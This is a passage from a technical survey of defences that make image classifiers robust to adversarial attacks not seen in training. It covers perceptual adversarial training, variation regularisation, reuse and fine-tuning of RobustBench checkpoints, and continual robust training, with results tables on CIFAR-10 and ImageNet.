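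Training against several attacks brings small and less certain gains against attacks not used in training. Kang and colleagues trained a network on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together, using twice the computation of ℓ2 training, and the average score over their six test attacks rose from 50.7 to 50.9. Training on ℓ∞ and ℓ1 together did worse than training on ℓ1 alone at the same budget. This is probably because the added norm covers few of the changes that attacks such as Snow or Elastic make.

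Kaufmann and colleagues report a more encouraging case. On the CIFAR-10 version of their benchmark, a network trained on three norms with meta-noise generation scored 51.1%, while one trained on ℓ∞ alone scored 39.8%. But the first network's clean accuracy of 88.9% matches that of the version in *MultiRobustBench* that used extra training images, so the additional norms may not explain the whole gain. Networks trained on a single norm with the much larger generated dataset scored about the same, 51.2% to 51.5%, with higher clean accuracy.

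An attack is therefore worth including when the defender has a specific reason to expect it and enough compute to run it throughout training, or to add it later by fine-tuning a robust model. The experiments suggest that more training images or better augmentation would prepare a model for unforeseen attacks better than spending the same compute on a second or third norm.

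## Training against a broader stand-in for unknown attacks

Adding norms to the training list does little against unlisted attacks. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) starts instead from the set of all changes too slight for people to notice. That set would include small pixel changes, faint recolouring and slight shifts. No program can compute it, because membership depends on human eyesight. Perceptual adversarial training therefore uses a stand-in, the set of all images within a fixed distance of the original, where distance is computed from a neural network's internal features.

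### Measuring distance with a network's features

The distance is LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity. It passes two images through an image classifier and compares the outputs of the inner layers. At each position in a layer, it rescales the channel values to a vector of length one, so that only their pattern counts. It then divides by the square root of the number of positions, so that large layers do not dominate. Joining all the layers gives one long vector φ(x) for each image, and the distance is

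d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

To check the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues showed paid participants an original and an attacked image for one second each and asked whether the two differed. They used seven attacks at three strengths. The share of "different" answers correlated at 0.94 with the average LPIPS distance computed from the features of AlexNet, an early image network. Different kinds of attack also had similar LPIPS distances, while their ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sizes varied widely. One moderate LPIPS budget can therefore cover several kinds of attack, which is the main argument for the method.

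Some of the changes were visible, though. At the strengths used in the ImageNet tests below, participants called 11% of the ℓ∞ pairs different, 27% of the pairs from the strongest LPIPS attack and 42% of the recoloured pairs. They also called 4.1% of identical pairs different.

### How the training attack works

The training objective is the min-max problem of ordinary adversarial training with a new allowed set:

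min over θ of E over (x, y) of [ max over x′ with d(x′, x) ≤ ε of loss(f(x′; θ), y) ]

The defender can compute d with a separate, fixed network such as AlexNet, or with the classifier being trained. In the second case, the threat model changes as the classifier learns.

The inner search is harder than under a pixel norm because LPIPS is itself a network. One attack, perceptual PGD, looks for the step δ that raises the loss fastest while changing the features by at most η. The best direction is (JᵀJ)⁻¹∇loss, where J is the matrix of derivatives of φ. This step moves pixels furthest in directions that hardly affect the features. The attack approximates this direction without inverting JᵀJ, then projects the image back into the budget.

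The stronger Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) replaces the hard limit with a penalty and maximises

loss(f(x′), y) − λ · max(0, d(x′, x) − ε)

The penalty is zero inside the budget and grows outside it. If the resulting image is outside the budget, the attack multiplies λ by ten and tries again, for up to five runs in total. If the image is still outside after the last run, the attack projects it back into the budget.

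This is too slow for training, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained with Fast-LPA, which raises λ from 1 to 10 in a single run and skips the projection. Some training images therefore exceed the stated budget, so the stated ε understates the source threat model. When they added the projection to one CIFAR-10 run, accuracy under a spatial attack fell from 46.4% to 17.9%.

### Accuracy under each attack

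Laidlaw and colleagues tested ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 against four attacks: ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, ℓ2 changes of up to 1, StAdv (which shifts pixels slightly) and ReColorAdv (which alters colours). "Union" is the share of images classified correctly under all four. LPA was limited to a perceptual distance of 0.5, measured with AlexNet.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union | LPA |
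|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| ℓ2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| All four, worst-case rule | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| Perceptual, own features, ε = 0.5 | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| Perceptual, AlexNet, ε = 1 | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

Perceptual training had the best union accuracy and took a quarter as long as training on all four attacks. But the AlexNet version lost more than 13 points of clean accuracy compared with ℓ2 training, and both versions did much worse against ℓ∞ attacks than the network trained on ℓ∞.

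The results on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, are more favourable. Here the union also includes the JPEG attack.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | JPEG | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| ℓ2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| Perceptual, own features | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |
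| Perceptual, AlexNet | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 | 1.6 |

On this dataset, the AlexNet version's accuracy stayed within a point of the ℓ2-trained network's on clean images and under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and JPEG attacks. Its accuracy was 16 points higher under StAdv and almost 10 points higher under ReColorAdv.

### Whether the test attacks were unseen

Laidlaw and colleagues present these results as evidence of robustness to unseen attacks, because training used none of the attacks in the union. Dai and colleagues objected in 2022 that this defence's source threat model already covers much of what the test attacks can do, so many of the test images would count as foreseen. They also note that the LPIPS attack was the strongest tested.

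The effect of the training budget supports the objection. The table shows AlexNet-based training on CIFAR-10 at three budgets. Dai and colleagues report the results for 0.5, and Laidlaw and colleagues report those for the other two.

| LPIPS budget in training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | StAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.6 | 38.8 | 44.3 | 5.8 | 2.1 |
| 0.7 | 80.0 | 35.5 | 41.3 | 33.2 | 16.7 |
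| 1.0 | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 27.8 |

At a budget of 0.5, the network was about as weak against StAdv as one trained on a pixel norm, and it became resistant only as the budget grew. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the four test attacks produced images at an average AlexNet distance of 1.13 from the originals. A budget of 1 nearly reaches that distance, and Fast-LPA sometimes exceeds its budget. The protection therefore seems to come mostly from training on images about as far from their originals as the test images are.

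In another of their experiments, training against a wider set of perturbations also helped, whether LPIPS or StAdv defined the set. Perceptual training reached 64.5% accuracy against StAdv, compared with 53.9% for training on StAdv itself. When they doubled the StAdv budget in training, accuracy at the original test budget rose to 76.1%.

LPA exposes a different weakness. The AlexNet version trained at an LPIPS budget of 1, which covers LPA limited to 0.5, yet the network labelled only 9.8% of images correctly under that attack. As with one-step training on pixel norms, training against a quick attack did not make the network robust to the strongest attacks within the source threat model.

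### Keeping features steady across the source threat model

Laidlaw and colleagues broadened the source threat model and kept the usual learning rule. Dai and colleagues did the opposite, taking the source threat model as fixed and changing the learning rule. They split a classifier into a feature extractor h and a final part that turns features into class scores. The variation of h over a threat model N is the expected largest difference between the features of two allowed images:

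V(h, N) = E over x of [ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

Suppose that the attacker's set T contains the source set S. Suppose also that the loss changes by at most ρ times any change in the class scores, and the scores by at most σ times any change in the features. Then

risk(f, T) − risk(f, S) ≤ ρσ · V(h, T)

We can prove this by comparing the worst image in T(x) with the worst in S(x). Their losses differ by at most ρσ times the distance between their features. Since both images lie in T(x), that distance is at most the largest feature difference within T(x). Averaging over x gives the bound.

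A defender who does not know T cannot compute V(h, T). The argument therefore requires an expansion function s, which increases with its input, approaches zero as its input does, and satisfies s(V(h, S)) ≥ V(h, T) for every feature extractor h that training could produce. If s exists, the extra risk is at most ρσ · s(V(h, S)), so the defender can lower the bound by reducing variation over S, without knowing T or s.

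Variation regularisation adds this quantity to the adversarial training loss:

E over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in S(x) of loss(f(x′), y) + λ · max over x₁, x₂ in S(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

To compute the second term, the program starts from two random points near x and uses gradient steps to push their features apart. This term doesn't require a class label, but the first term does. In the main experiments, the features are the logits, the class scores before the network turns them into probabilities.

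### When the bound tells a defender nothing

The bound gives no guarantee when no expansion function exists. The simplest case is ordinary training, where S(x) contains only x. Every feature extractor then has zero variation over S, however much its features change elsewhere. A milder version of the problem arises when a flexible network's features stay steady inside S but change sharply just outside it.

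Dai and colleagues proved that an expansion function exists for linear features and norm budgets, provided that the feature map does not stretch some directions more than B times as much as others. For an ℓ2 budget that grows from ε₁ to ε₂, it is

s(z) = B · (ε₂/ε₁) · z

For ℓ∞ budgets, the proof adds a factor of √n, where n is the number of input values. This factor is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, so even the guarantee for linear models can be very weak. No such proof exists for neural networks. Dai and colleagues measured 315 ResNet-18s and found that a straight line could bound target variation for each pair of threat models they plotted, but they needed the target attack to draw that line.

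Even when the expansion function is known, the loss it predicts may be too high to be useful. For a network trained at 8/255 in ℓ∞, the estimated line predicted a loss of up to 12.85 at 16/255, while the measured loss was 2.44. With regularisation, the prediction fell to 3.64 and the measured loss to 1.76. A classifier that gives each of ten classes the same probability has a loss of about 2.30, so neither prediction rules out a network that does worse than this classifier. The predictions also rest on estimated quantities and are not guarantees. In another case, the measured loss of 1.51 exceeded the predicted 1.16.

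A small gap between source and target risk is also not enough. If the features are the same for every input, the variation and the gap are both zero, but the classifier can do no better than guessing.

### What the regulariser gained

Each cell in the next table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy without and then with variation regularisation. The first two rows use ResNet-18s and count an image as correct under StAdv only if the model also classifies it correctly under the source attack. These targets strictly contain the source set, so they are unforeseen in the strict sense. The test budgets also differ between the pixel-norm and LPIPS rows, so union accuracies are comparable only within each pair.

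| Source threat model | Clean | StAdv | Union | LPA at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 88.5 → 85.2 | 0.8 → 34.4 | 0.3 → 11.8 | not reported here |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 82.8 → 72.9 | 4.4 → 18.6 | 2.5 → 12.6 | not reported here |
| LPIPS, 0.5 | 86.6 → 85.1 | 5.8 → 44.9 | 2.1 → 24.9 | 2.2 → 29.7 |
| LPIPS, 1 | 71.6 → 72.5 | 64.5 → 61.8 | 27.8 → 28.8 | 9.8 → 30.8 |

Regularisation preserved accuracy under the source attack for both pixel norms, but lowered clean accuracy by 3.3 points with ℓ2 and 9.9 with ℓ∞. A larger network trained on ℓ∞ lost 13.2 points. The gains were also uneven, and for the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18, accuracy on the union of the source attack and ℓ2 changes of size 1 fell from 24.9% to 24.4%.

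At a training budget of 1, regularisation raised accuracy under LPA by 21 points, the largest gain in that row. LPA at 0.5 lies inside the source threat model, so this gain repaired part of the earlier failure there and does not show robustness to an unforeseen attack. The network trained with regularisation at an LPIPS budget of 0.5 is the more useful result for a defender. Its union accuracy came within three points of what unregularised training reached at a budget of 1, and its clean accuracy was 13.5 points higher.

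### A separate budget for each image

Both methods still fix one ε for every training image. Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, removed it and let the attack choose the size of each perturbation δ by maximising

loss(f(x + δ), y) − λ‖δ‖₂

This penalty applies to any perturbation, while LPA's applies only beyond ε. The attack enlarges δ as long as the added loss outweighs the penalty. It makes large changes to images that the network classifies correctly and confidently, and almost none to images that the network confidently misclassifies. The defender still sets the overall strength through λ. A smaller λ allows larger perturbations and lowers clean accuracy.

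Azizmalayeri and Rohban argue that λ also limits how fast the worst-case loss grows with the size of the attack, so a slightly larger attack should raise that loss only slightly. The argument applies to small differences in ℓ2 size and offers little assurance about larger ones.

They tuned several defences to about 80% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and compared them on seven kinds of change not used in training. Their network averaged 55.4% and perceptual training 49.4%. On ImageNet-100, at about 70% clean accuracy, their network averaged 40.5% and perceptual training 37.4%. Each step of the new attack also takes less computation than a Fast-LPA step, and the attack needs five steps where Fast-LPA uses ten.

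The CIFAR-10 average includes random noise and blur, which no attacker has optimised, and JPEG, on which ordinary ℓ2 training also does well. The lead shrinks from 5.9 points to 2.0 when only the other four attacks are counted. Perceptual training remained better under StAdv, by 45.3% to 41.6%. Varying the budget by image seems to help by itself. When Azizmalayeri and Rohban scaled ordinary PGD budgets by the network's confidence in the correct class, the average rose from 40.8% to 44.5% for ℓ∞ training and from 47.7% to 48.6% for ℓ2.

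### Later tests of the gains

Both methods have done less well in wider tests. In the worst-case ranking of *MultiRobustBench*, Dai and colleagues found that adding variation regularisation to perceptual training raised its score only from 3.04 to 3.30, the highest in the ranking.

Recent work also questions whether LPIPS measures what people see. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) lists it among the image distances that adversarial perturbations can mislead. *BiRQA* (2026) found that under ℓ∞ changes of up to 10/255, LPIPS agreed less well with human quality ratings than a newer measure did. Adversarially training the measures reduced the effect of these changes. An LPIPS budget may therefore exclude some images that look unchanged and admit others that look different. Dai and colleagues' position paper describes one response, a hardened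 version called R-LPIPS, which its designers used to define the threat model for adversarial training.

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest recent test of variation regularisation in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on one norm and tested them on twelve attacks, including the eight core attacks of ImageNet-UA.

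| Training | Clean | Average of twelve | Union of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 91.1 | 44.3 | 0.1 |
| ℓ2 with variation regularisation | 90.0 | 48.9 | 5.4 |
| ℓ2 with uniform-noise regularisation | 88.3 | 49.2 | 6.2 |
| ℓ∞ | 85.5 | 48.7 | 1.3 |
| ℓ∞ with variation regularisation | 82.6 | 50.5 | 5.1 |
| ℓ∞ with uniform-noise regularisation | 78.0 | 51.6 | 8.4 |

The gains persist but are small. For ℓ∞ training, StAdv and ReColorAdv account for most of the rise in the average. Over the eight ImageNet-UA attacks, variation regularisation added only about half a point. Penalising the change in logits under random noise did about as well on these measures without searching for a worst case. But it weakened protection against the training attack. With uniform noise, accuracy under ℓ∞ fell from 51.0% to 40.6%, while with variation regularisation it was 51.5%.

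The same paper also gives a bound that does not require T to contain S, so it covers pairs such as ℓ∞ and ℓ2. It bounds the gap using how far each attack can move the logits from their clean-image values, plus a term for the finite sample. One of those distances depends on the target attack, so a defender cannot evaluate the bound without knowing that attack.

Dai and colleagues therefore use regularisation to prepare a network for later fine-tuning against new attacks. They trained a network on ℓ2 attacks and then fine-tuned it on StAdv alone, as a defender might after discovering that attack. Without regularisation, fine-tuning reduced accuracy under ℓ2 attacks from 69.7% to 45.5%. When they penalised the largest distance between clean and attacked logits in both stages, ℓ2 accuracy fell only from 69.8% to 62.2%, and accuracy under StAdv was 61.5%, compared with 54.5% without regularisation.

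## Starting from a robust classifier that someone else trained

Many defenders never run adversarial training themselves. They download an adversarially pre-trained classifier, one that somebody else has already trained against attacks, and its source threat model comes with it. The main public collection is RobustBench, a leaderboard and library of robust image classifiers that tests each entry with AutoAttack. Bunzel counts 186 models in its four norm-based tracks:

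| Images | Norm and budget | Models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 |

About nine in ten of these models defend against ℓ∞ changes. None of the four tracks covers ℓ1 attacks, or ℓ2 attacks on ImageNet. A defender who expects attacks other than ℓ∞ will probably have to start from a classifier trained against a different attack.

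### What the maker has already fixed

A checkpoint (a saved set of trained weights) reflects many decisions about training, as the recipe in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* shows. The paper's best CIFAR-10 network reached 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a record in 2024.

| Decision | Setting for this network | What a later user can do about it |
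|---|---|---|
| Norm and budget | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Test other norms and budgets, then fine-tune |
| Training attack | PGD, ten steps of size 2/255 | Test with stronger attacks |
| Classes | The ten CIFAR-10 classes | Replace the last layer and train it on new labels |
| Data | CIFAR-10 photographs and generated images | Add data in fine-tuning |
| Loss | TRADES, with weight 5 on the robustness term | Use another loss in fine-tuning |

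TRADES trains a classifier to minimize its error on clean images plus a penalty on the difference between its outputs for clean and attacked images. The weight on that penalty determines how much clean accuracy the developer gives up for robustness.

A defender who has the weights and some labelled test images can measure clean accuracy and run any known attack at any budget. This is worth doing even for attacks the maker has already tested. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, retested the CIFAR-10 network that Maini and colleagues had trained with multi steepest descent. Its measured accuracy on the union of three norms fell from the 47.0% first reported to 41.4%, mainly because the new attacks were stronger.

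A defender cannot tell from the weights which images the maker trained on, or which other settings the maker tried and rejected. RobustBench lists the architecture, the year and whether the maker used extra data, but a defender has to rely on the maker's paper or code for the training attack and the loss function. Measuring how much the robust training reduced clean accuracy requires an ordinary network of the same design. Bunzel found a published accuracy for exactly the same design for only 90 of the 186 models and used a related design for another 94. By these comparisons, the average drop was 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100.

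### What the best public models cost to train

The strongest argument for reusing a robust classifier is the amount of computation needed to train one. An ordinary training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes (running the network once on an image). With the recipe above, a training step takes about 27, or nine times as much. Each of the ten PGD steps takes two, one to compute the loss and one to compute its gradient with respect to the image. The clean image takes one more, and the TRADES loss and the weight update take six.

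Training the record network also required far more images than the 50,000 photographs in CIFAR-10's training set. It used 500 million generated examples, drawn from about 300 million distinct images, with one real photograph mixed in for every seven generated ones. The whole run took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

To find out what more computation would bring, the same study trained networks of many sizes on datasets of many sizes and fitted a formula to the results:

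loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the runs. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither changes E. In the fuller version, E and B depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with perfect generated images. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, about a billion times as many as the record run used.

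The previous best network had 267 million weights and 70.69% robust accuracy. Better planning of the same training budget produced a network of 79 million weights, trained on more images, that reached 71.59%. It also takes less than a third as much compute to run.

Progress since then has been slow. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison, at 75.28%, has the same architecture as the 2024 record network and is only 1.6 points better. The newest models in that track date from 2024. Few defenders could train a network this robust themselves, so most will either reuse one or accept lower robustness.

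### Testing a checkpoint outside its own norm

All the robust accuracies above are for ℓ∞ at 8/255. Croce and Hein tested older RobustBench models with budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. The WideResNets in the table are named by depth and width, so WideResNet-70-16 is the largest.

| CIFAR-10 checkpoint | Training norm | Extra images | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ℓ∞ | No | 50.9 | 59.4 | 5.0 |
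| WideResNet-34-20 | ℓ∞ | No | 56.6 | 63.7 | 8.5 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | ℓ∞ | Yes | 62.9 | 67.2 | 10.8 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | ℓ∞ | Yes | 65.6 | 66.9 | 8.1 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | ℓ2 | Yes | 43.1 | 81.7 | 34.6 |

The ℓ∞ checkpoints keep a fair amount of accuracy under ℓ2 attacks but almost none under ℓ1 attacks. The harm from the ℓ2 mismatch is easy to miss, because the largest ℓ∞ network scores slightly higher under ℓ2 than under ℓ∞. It shows only in the last row, where a network of the same size trained for ℓ2 scores almost 15 points higher under ℓ2.

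These figures also give some evidence on whether scale helps against untrained norms. From the first row to the fourth, accuracy rose by 14.7 points under ℓ∞, the training norm, 7.5 under ℓ2, the norm closest to it, and 3.1 under ℓ1. The third and fourth rows are a cleaner comparison because both networks come from the same team and used extra images. The larger network was better under ℓ∞ but no better under the other two norms. With 1,000 test images, differences of two or three points may be chance, but a large benefit from size would have been visible.

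More training data may help more than a larger network. The networks that Kaufmann and colleagues trained on a thousand times as many generated images scored several points higher against attacks not used in training. This report has no comparable ℓ2 and ℓ1 results for the 2024 record network, so its 73.71% may not carry over to those attacks.

On ImageNet, the architecture mattered more than the leaderboard score. A ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, DeiT-S, had nearly the same accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of size 4/255 (36.7% and 35.6%). Under ℓ2 changes of size 2, the ResNet-50's accuracy was 15.6% and the transformer's was 40.1%, so a defender choosing by ℓ∞ score alone would have picked the model that was much weaker under ℓ2.

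Croce and Hein trained several WideResNet-28-10s and tested them on eight attacks that do not use these norms. Three change only part of the image: 18 single pixels, a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, or a frame one pixel wide. The other five are fog, snow, Gabor noise, elastic distortion and JPEG.

| Test attack | No adversarial training | Trained on ℓ∞ | Trained on ℓ∞ and ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 94.4 | 81.9 | 79.1 |
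| Single pixels | 0.1 | 7.3 | 39.5 |
| Patch | 8.1 | 21.6 | 37.7 |
| Frame | 2.6 | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Fog | 47.3 | 36.0 | 34.8 |
| Snow | 3.9 | 35.9 | 33.4 |
| Gabor | 35.0 | 52.5 | 50.2 |
| Elastic | 0.2 | 59.4 | 58.6 |
| JPEG | 0.0 | 5.1 | 38.7 |
| Average of the eight | 12.2 | 30.5 | 40.4 |

The ℓ∞ network improved on the undefended one under seven attacks but lost 11 points under fog. It classified only 2.0% of images correctly under all eight attacks. Adding ℓ1 to training raised average accuracy by ten points, a larger gain than in most of the earlier multi-attack comparisons. The whole gain came from JPEG and the three attacks that concentrate their changes on a few pixels, as ℓ1 attacks do. The network trained on both norms did slightly worse under fog, snow, Gabor noise and elastic distortion.

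A mismatch can also arise when the later task has different images and classes. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained ImageNet networks at different ℓ2 budgets and fine-tuned them on other datasets. The robust networks were often more accurate on clean images than ordinary ones, but the best pre-training budget varied widely: 3 for CIFAR-10, 1 for CIFAR-100, and about a tenth as large for most of the other datasets. These results help in choosing a checkpoint for a new task, but they don't show how robust the fine-tuned network will be, because they measure only clean accuracy.

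### Fine-tuning for other norms

Fixing a mismatch in norm often takes little compute. Croce and Hein's method, extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT), takes a checkpoint that is robust to one norm and briefly fine-tunes it on ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. It omits ℓ2 attacks because of a geometric argument.

Suppose that a linear classifier labels an image correctly after every change in the ℓ∞ set and every change in the ℓ1 set. All the inputs that it labels wrongly lie on the far side of a flat boundary. If neither set crosses that boundary, no weighted average of their members can cross it either. The classifier is therefore robust to the whole convex hull, the set of all such averages. The largest ℓ2 budget that fits into the hull is approximately

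ε₂ ≈ √(ε₁ · ε∞)

For budgets of 12 and 8/255, this gives about 0.6, which covers the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Without the averages, the two sets together contain every change only up to an ℓ2 size of about 0.22.

Neural networks are not linear, so the hull argument is a rule of thumb for them. Croce and Hein tested it by fine-tuning networks with several pairs of budgets that had the same product. If the argument holds, ℓ2 robustness should be about the same for all pairs, even though the ℓ2 budget covered without averages ranges from 0.13 to 0.44. The measured ℓ2 robustness was similar for all pairs.

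The training itself runs as follows:

1. Keep a running average of the network's error under ℓ∞ attacks and under ℓ1 attacks, starting afresh at each epoch (one pass through the training data).
2. For each batch of images, choose one of the two attacks at random, with probability proportional to its current error.
3. Attack the batch within that norm's budget, using ten gradient steps on CIFAR-10.
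4. Update the weights on the attacked images and their labels, and return to step 2.

If the errors are 92% under ℓ1 and 34% under ℓ∞, the program picks ℓ1 for about 73% of batches. The norm with the higher error gets more training until the two errors approach each other. Because the program uses only one attack per batch, an epoch takes about as long as in ordinary adversarial training. An epoch took 160 seconds for a ResNet-18, compared with 466 for the worst-case rule over three norms.

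Croce and Hein fine-tuned for three epochs on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. Each cell in the table below gives robust accuracy before and after fine-tuning. The ImageNet budgets are 4/255 in ℓ∞, 2 in ℓ2 and 255 in ℓ1. XCiT-S is another small vision transformer.

| Checkpoint and original norm | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, ℓ∞ | 50.9 → 46.0 | 59.4 → 70.1 | 5.0 → 49.2 | 5.0 → 43.4 |
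| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16, ℓ∞ | 65.6 → 54.3 | 66.9 → 78.2 | 8.1 → 58.3 | 8.1 → 51.2 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16, ℓ2 | 43.1 → 51.9 | 81.7 → 79.2 | 34.6 → 58.8 | 32.4 → 49.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, ℓ∞ | 29.8 → 27.3 | 17.7 → 41.1 | 0.0 → 24.0 | 0.0 → 21.7 |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S, ℓ∞ | 41.7 → 36.4 | 45.3 → 51.3 | 2.7 → 28.4 | 2.7 → 26.7 |

The classifier loses part of its original protection in the process. Across five CIFAR-10 checkpoints trained against ℓ∞ attacks, accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks fell by 4.9 to 11.3 points, and the most robust checkpoint lost the most. Across four ImageNet checkpoints, it fell by 2.5 to 7.5 points, and clean accuracy fell by 3.8 to 8.1 points.

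Most of the benefit depends on starting from a robust network. Three epochs of E-AT on an ordinary ResNet-18 reduced clean accuracy from 94.4% to 66.6% and gave only 29.8% robust accuracy against the union of norms. The same three epochs on an ℓ∞-robust ResNet-18 gave 82.3% clean accuracy and 41.2% union accuracy, close to the 42.4% that E-AT reached in 80 epochs from random weights. Robust features learned against one norm evidently remain useful against others, even when the checkpoint shows almost no robustness to them.

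### Adding attacks as they appear

E-AT assumes that the defender knows all the relevant norms when fine-tuning. Dai and colleagues argue in a position paper that defenders should also plan for attacks discovered after deployment. When a new attack appears, a defence should immediately resist it to some degree and recover fully soon after, while keeping its accuracy on clean images and its protection against earlier attacks.

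Continual robust training, which Dai and colleagues tested in 2025, follows this plan. The defender first trains on the known attack. Whenever a new one appears, the defender adds it to the list and fine-tunes for ten epochs, choosing one attack per batch by Croce and Hein's rule. In the regularised version, both stages minimise

loss(h(x′), y) + λ · max over x″ in N(x) of ‖h(x″) − h(x)‖₂

Here h gives the logits, x′ is the attacked image, and N is the threat model of the attack chosen for that batch. The second term is the penalty on logit changes described in the previous section. The program computes this penalty with a single gradient step to save time.

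The main CIFAR-10 experiment began with ℓ2 and then added StAdv, ℓ∞ and ReColorAdv in turn. Each cell shows the result without the penalty, then with it. The union includes only the attacks introduced so far.

| Newest attack | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColorAdv | Union of known attacks | Hours for this stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 69.7 → 69.8 | 2.1 → 48.2 | 28.4 → 34.0 | 44.9 → 65.5 | 69.7 → 69.8 | 8.7 → 17.2 |
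| StAdv | 57.9 → 59.2 | 54.3 → 65.1 | 14.4 → 15.4 | 51.1 → 63.3 | 48.1 → 55.8 | 2.4 → 3.5 |
| ℓ∞ | 67.3 → 68.0 | 48.1 → 61.6 | 33.4 → 36.6 | 62.5 → 72.2 | 29.0 → 35.7 | 2.3 → 2.9 |
| ReColorAdv | 68.8 → 68.1 | 44.8 → 58.5 | 36.0 → 36.4 | 68.1 → 72.4 | 29.4 → 34.9 | 2.3 → 3.4 |

With the penalty, accuracy under ℓ2 dropped by more than ten points when StAdv was added, but it ended only 1.7 points below its starting value. Training on ℓ∞ probably recovered most of the loss, since the two norms overlap. Accuracy against attacks the defender had not yet learned of was less stable. The regularised network started at 34.0% under ℓ∞, but fine-tuning for StAdv cut that to 15.4% before the defender knew about ℓ∞.

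Returning to old attacks during fine-tuning matters more than the penalty. When Dai and colleagues fine-tuned only on the newest attack, accuracy under StAdv fell from 54.5% to 3.9% by the end of the sequence. The penalty slowed this loss, but accuracy still fell from 61.5% to 25.8%.

The regularised method is closer to the other methods than the table suggests. Fine-tuning by the worst-case rule, without any penalty, reached 36.0% on the final union, slightly above the regularised method's 34.9%, and each took about 27 hours to train in total. The regularised method takes twice as long at the start but needs only 3.4 hours for the last update, compared with 8.5 for the worst-case rule, so it suits a defender who must respond quickly.

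Training from scratch on all four attacks with the worst-case rule reached 37.4% in 61 hours. On CIFAR-100 and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch also did better than continual training.

Someone who downloads a checkpoint can still add the penalty during fine-tuning. Dai and colleagues tried this on the ImageNet subset for 144 pairs of old and new attacks, starting from networks trained without any penalty. Adding the penalty improved accuracy on the union of the two attacks for most pairs, by up to 8.7 points. Penalising the effect of random noise, which had helped in initial training, lowered the union accuracy for many pairs.

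All these methods require the defender to run the new attack during training, but a company under attack may have only the altered images that reached its system. Dai and colleagues' position paper treats recovery from such images as a separate, harder problem.

### When attackers hold the same weights

Anyone, including the attacker, can download a public checkpoint. A defender who uses one unchanged therefore lacks the extra protection that a private model would have. This doesn't invalidate the checkpoint's RobustBench score, because AutoAttack already assumes full access to the weights.

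In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how large that protection can be. They took four robust ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench, attacked each with ten steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and tested the attacked images on the other three. All four classifiers had labelled the clean versions correctly. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

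| Attack made on | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2 | 1.4 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8 | 14.2 | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| ViT-B | 7.4 | 1.6 | 42.0 | 5.4 |
| Swin-B | 7.0 | 2.2 | 13.6 | 32.4 |

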